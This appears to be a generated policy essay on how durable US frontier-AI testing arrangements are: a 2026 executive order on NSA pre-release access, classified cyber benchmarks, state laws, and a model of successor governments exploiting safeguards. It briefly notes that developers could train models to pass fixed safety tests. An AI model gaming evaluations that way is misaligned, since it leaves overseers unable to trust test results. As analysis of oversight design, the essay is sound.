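Trump's main policy on testing the most capable models is in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered making developers submit such models for review before release, but settled on a voluntary arrangement.

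The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for giving the government early access to AI models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

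Trump replaced Biden's fixed number with a benchmark that measures what a model can do. This should be a better guide to danger, since a small model with exceptional hacking skills would qualify and a large but harmless one would not. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is dangerous in biology. And because the benchmark is classified, a developer may be unable to tell during training whether its model will qualify.

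NIST has a minor role. The officials designing the process must consult its director, among others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. NIST normally publishes its methods, so outsiders can criticise or reuse them.

Developers' cooperation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, according to CSIS. A company that refused to join the testing arrangement would have to consider what else the government could do. This pressure may help keep companies involved, but it depends on the president's priorities and could disappear if those change.

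### Why tests are harder to preserve than documents

Anyone can copy a published document and keep it for almost nothing, but a testing programme has to pay specialists, buy computing power and persuade developers to cooperate every year. If a team of 40 loses a quarter of its members each year and may not hire replacements, about 13 (40 × 0.75^4) are left after four years. A new president could therefore reduce the programme to a third of its size over one term without announcing any decision.

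The remaining staff would also find the job harder. As models improve, a benchmark stops distinguishing between them because they all get nearly full marks. People who understand the newest models then have to write harder questions, and they need early access to those models. If the developers withdraw that access, the government can test a model only after its release, when it is too late to delay the release.

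Classification makes a programme still more dependent on the government. A state legislature could name a NIST guide in a statute, and an insurer could ask whether a company followed it. Neither could make much use of a classified NSA benchmark that their experts weren't allowed to read, and a court could not easily use it to judge whether a developer had been careful. If a future president ended the programme, nobody outside the government could continue it.

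Some secrecy is hard to avoid. If the NSA published all its questions on hacking, developers could train models to answer them, and the questions might help attackers. The agency could keep the questions secret while publishing the method, the passing score and a summary of the results. NIST's AITE partly works this way, with public rules and hidden data. Other organisations could build on what the agency published, though they would still have to write new questions.

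Developers could also make cooperation more durable through their own safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to give CAISI early access to every frontier model, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. The company could still change its framework, and the promise would mean little if CAISI had no staff to run the tests.

### Design choices and their costs

Legislators who want a safety policy to last can choose among several arrangements, and most of them trade one weakness for another.

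| Choice | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a number or text into a statute | Neither a president nor an agency can change it | Only the legislature can correct it |
| Give an agency a permanent task by statute | The agency cannot simply abandon the work | Political appointees still influence the content |
| Dated reference | Later political rewriting has no effect | The law misses improvements |
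| Open reference | The law keeps up with new versions | Whoever edits the standard can change the law |
| Private or international maintainer | No single government controls the text | Voters have less influence, and companies may have more |
| Scheduled review | Someone has to consider whether the text still works | Opponents get a regular opportunity to weaken it |

Copying the 10^26 threshold into three laws makes it harder to update. If it becomes a poor test, three legislatures will have to amend their laws, and a developer could face different definitions in the meantime. A federal agency could have changed the number once, in its own regulation, for the whole country. But an agency hostile to the policy could also have raised the number until it covered no models.

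California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The department must consider international standards, federal law, whether developers can tell in advance if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Its recommendations aren't binding, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until legislators change it. A stronger rule would make the threshold expire unless the legislature renewed it. That would force a decision, but a deadlocked legislature could let the whole policy lapse by accident.

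New York gave officials more power. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without returning to the legislature, so it could respond to a new danger within months. But a future governor could appoint a superintendent who does only what the statute requires.

A private or international maintainer protects a standard from a hostile White House, as the handover of BS 7799 to an international committee protected it from British ministers. But the maintainer might not be independent of the AI companies, which have the most technical knowledge and can afford to send staff to committee meetings. International standards also usually take about three years to develop, and a leading developer may release many new models in that time.

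*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding for AI evaluation. It objects that developers' safety claims still rest on evaluations they carry out themselves or commission from evaluators they have chosen. Paying evaluators from a source other than the developers they examine would address an obvious conflict of interest, but whoever funded the clearinghouse could threaten to withdraw the money.

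These choices can be combined. A statute could require developers to test for certain dangers, leave the methods to an outside standard, and let a state agency reject a new version that weakened protection. The federal substitutes in the three state laws come close to this for incident reporting. This arrangement takes more staff and expertise than simply referring to a standard, and states with small budgets may not be able to run it well.

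### Whether safety policy should last

Hiring a safety team and building a testing process take time, and a developer has less reason to invest in them if the rules may disappear at the next election. Companies learn to wait after a few reversals like the Pentagon's suspension of outside certification in July 2026, when contractors that had already paid for an assessment had spent money that slower competitors saved.

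Continuity in testing also matters for safety, because a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on who is president. A period without testing could lead to harm that a later government cannot undo. Stable tests let researchers compare models from year to year. If every administration starts again with new categories, they cannot tell whether models are becoming safer.

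The main objection is that keeping parts of Biden's AI order alive by other means can look like a way around the 2024 election result. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal the order, so the revocation carried out a commitment that voters could have read before the election. The objection is weak against the state laws, because elected legislators passed them and can repeal them. It is stronger against a standard that survives through insurers' forms or a private committee's decisions, because voters can't remove the insurers or the committee members.

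The three laws also have some force across state lines. Crowell & Moring notes that they reach any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice includes every major developer in the world. Someone in Texas may therefore use a model from a company that follows California's rules. Many national markets work this way, but it is one reason members of both parties in Congress want a federal law.

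Lock-in is a more serious problem for AI than for most technologies. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and the law's framework and audit duties begin 18 months later, in January 2028. At the doubling rate Trout and colleagues reported, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone would grow more than twentyfold before the first audit. Legislators can hardly predict which tests will matter by then, but they can be more confident that developers should still have to report serious incidents, protect their model weights and explain how they decide to release a model. Duties like these suit permanent law better than numerical thresholds or particular tests do.

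Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, raises a different objection, that a later government can learn to exploit the safeguards it inherits. The paper concerns governments' own use of AI, for example to review applications or enforce regulations. To make such systems lawful, officials turn broad legal principles into fixed criteria and keep records of each decision. The criteria and records make violations easier to detect, but they also show people inside the government exactly what will pass.

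Peterson models this formally. Actions are clearly permissible, clearly impermissible, or disputed, and a review procedure marks each one "pass" or "flag". After an election, an autocratic government takes power with probability δ and inherits the procedure. The government can break the rules openly and risk detection, or search the disputed cases for harmful actions that pass. Once the rules deter open violations, reforms that make the system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the overall danger, because they make this search easier.

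Peterson's example is a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, the leader would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and some might refuse or talk to the press. If the agency reviewed cases with a language model, a few officials could revise their paperwork until it passed. Peterson recommends judging safeguards partly by how useful they would be to a hostile successor, but does not conclude that governments should abandon standards or audits.

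The result is theoretical and does not transfer directly to rules for AI developers. Developers could learn to pass a fixed safety test, much as officials in the model learn to pass a review. But the lack of fixed criteria is probably the easiest part of Trump's testing arrangement to abuse. Officials help choose which companies get early access to a powerful model, and a future administration could use that role to reward its friends. Clearer public criteria would make such favouritism easier to spot, even if they also made the test easier to game.

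The state laws give a hostile government fewer opportunities, because a developer can be penalised for breaking its own safety framework only if an elected attorney general sues and persuades a court.
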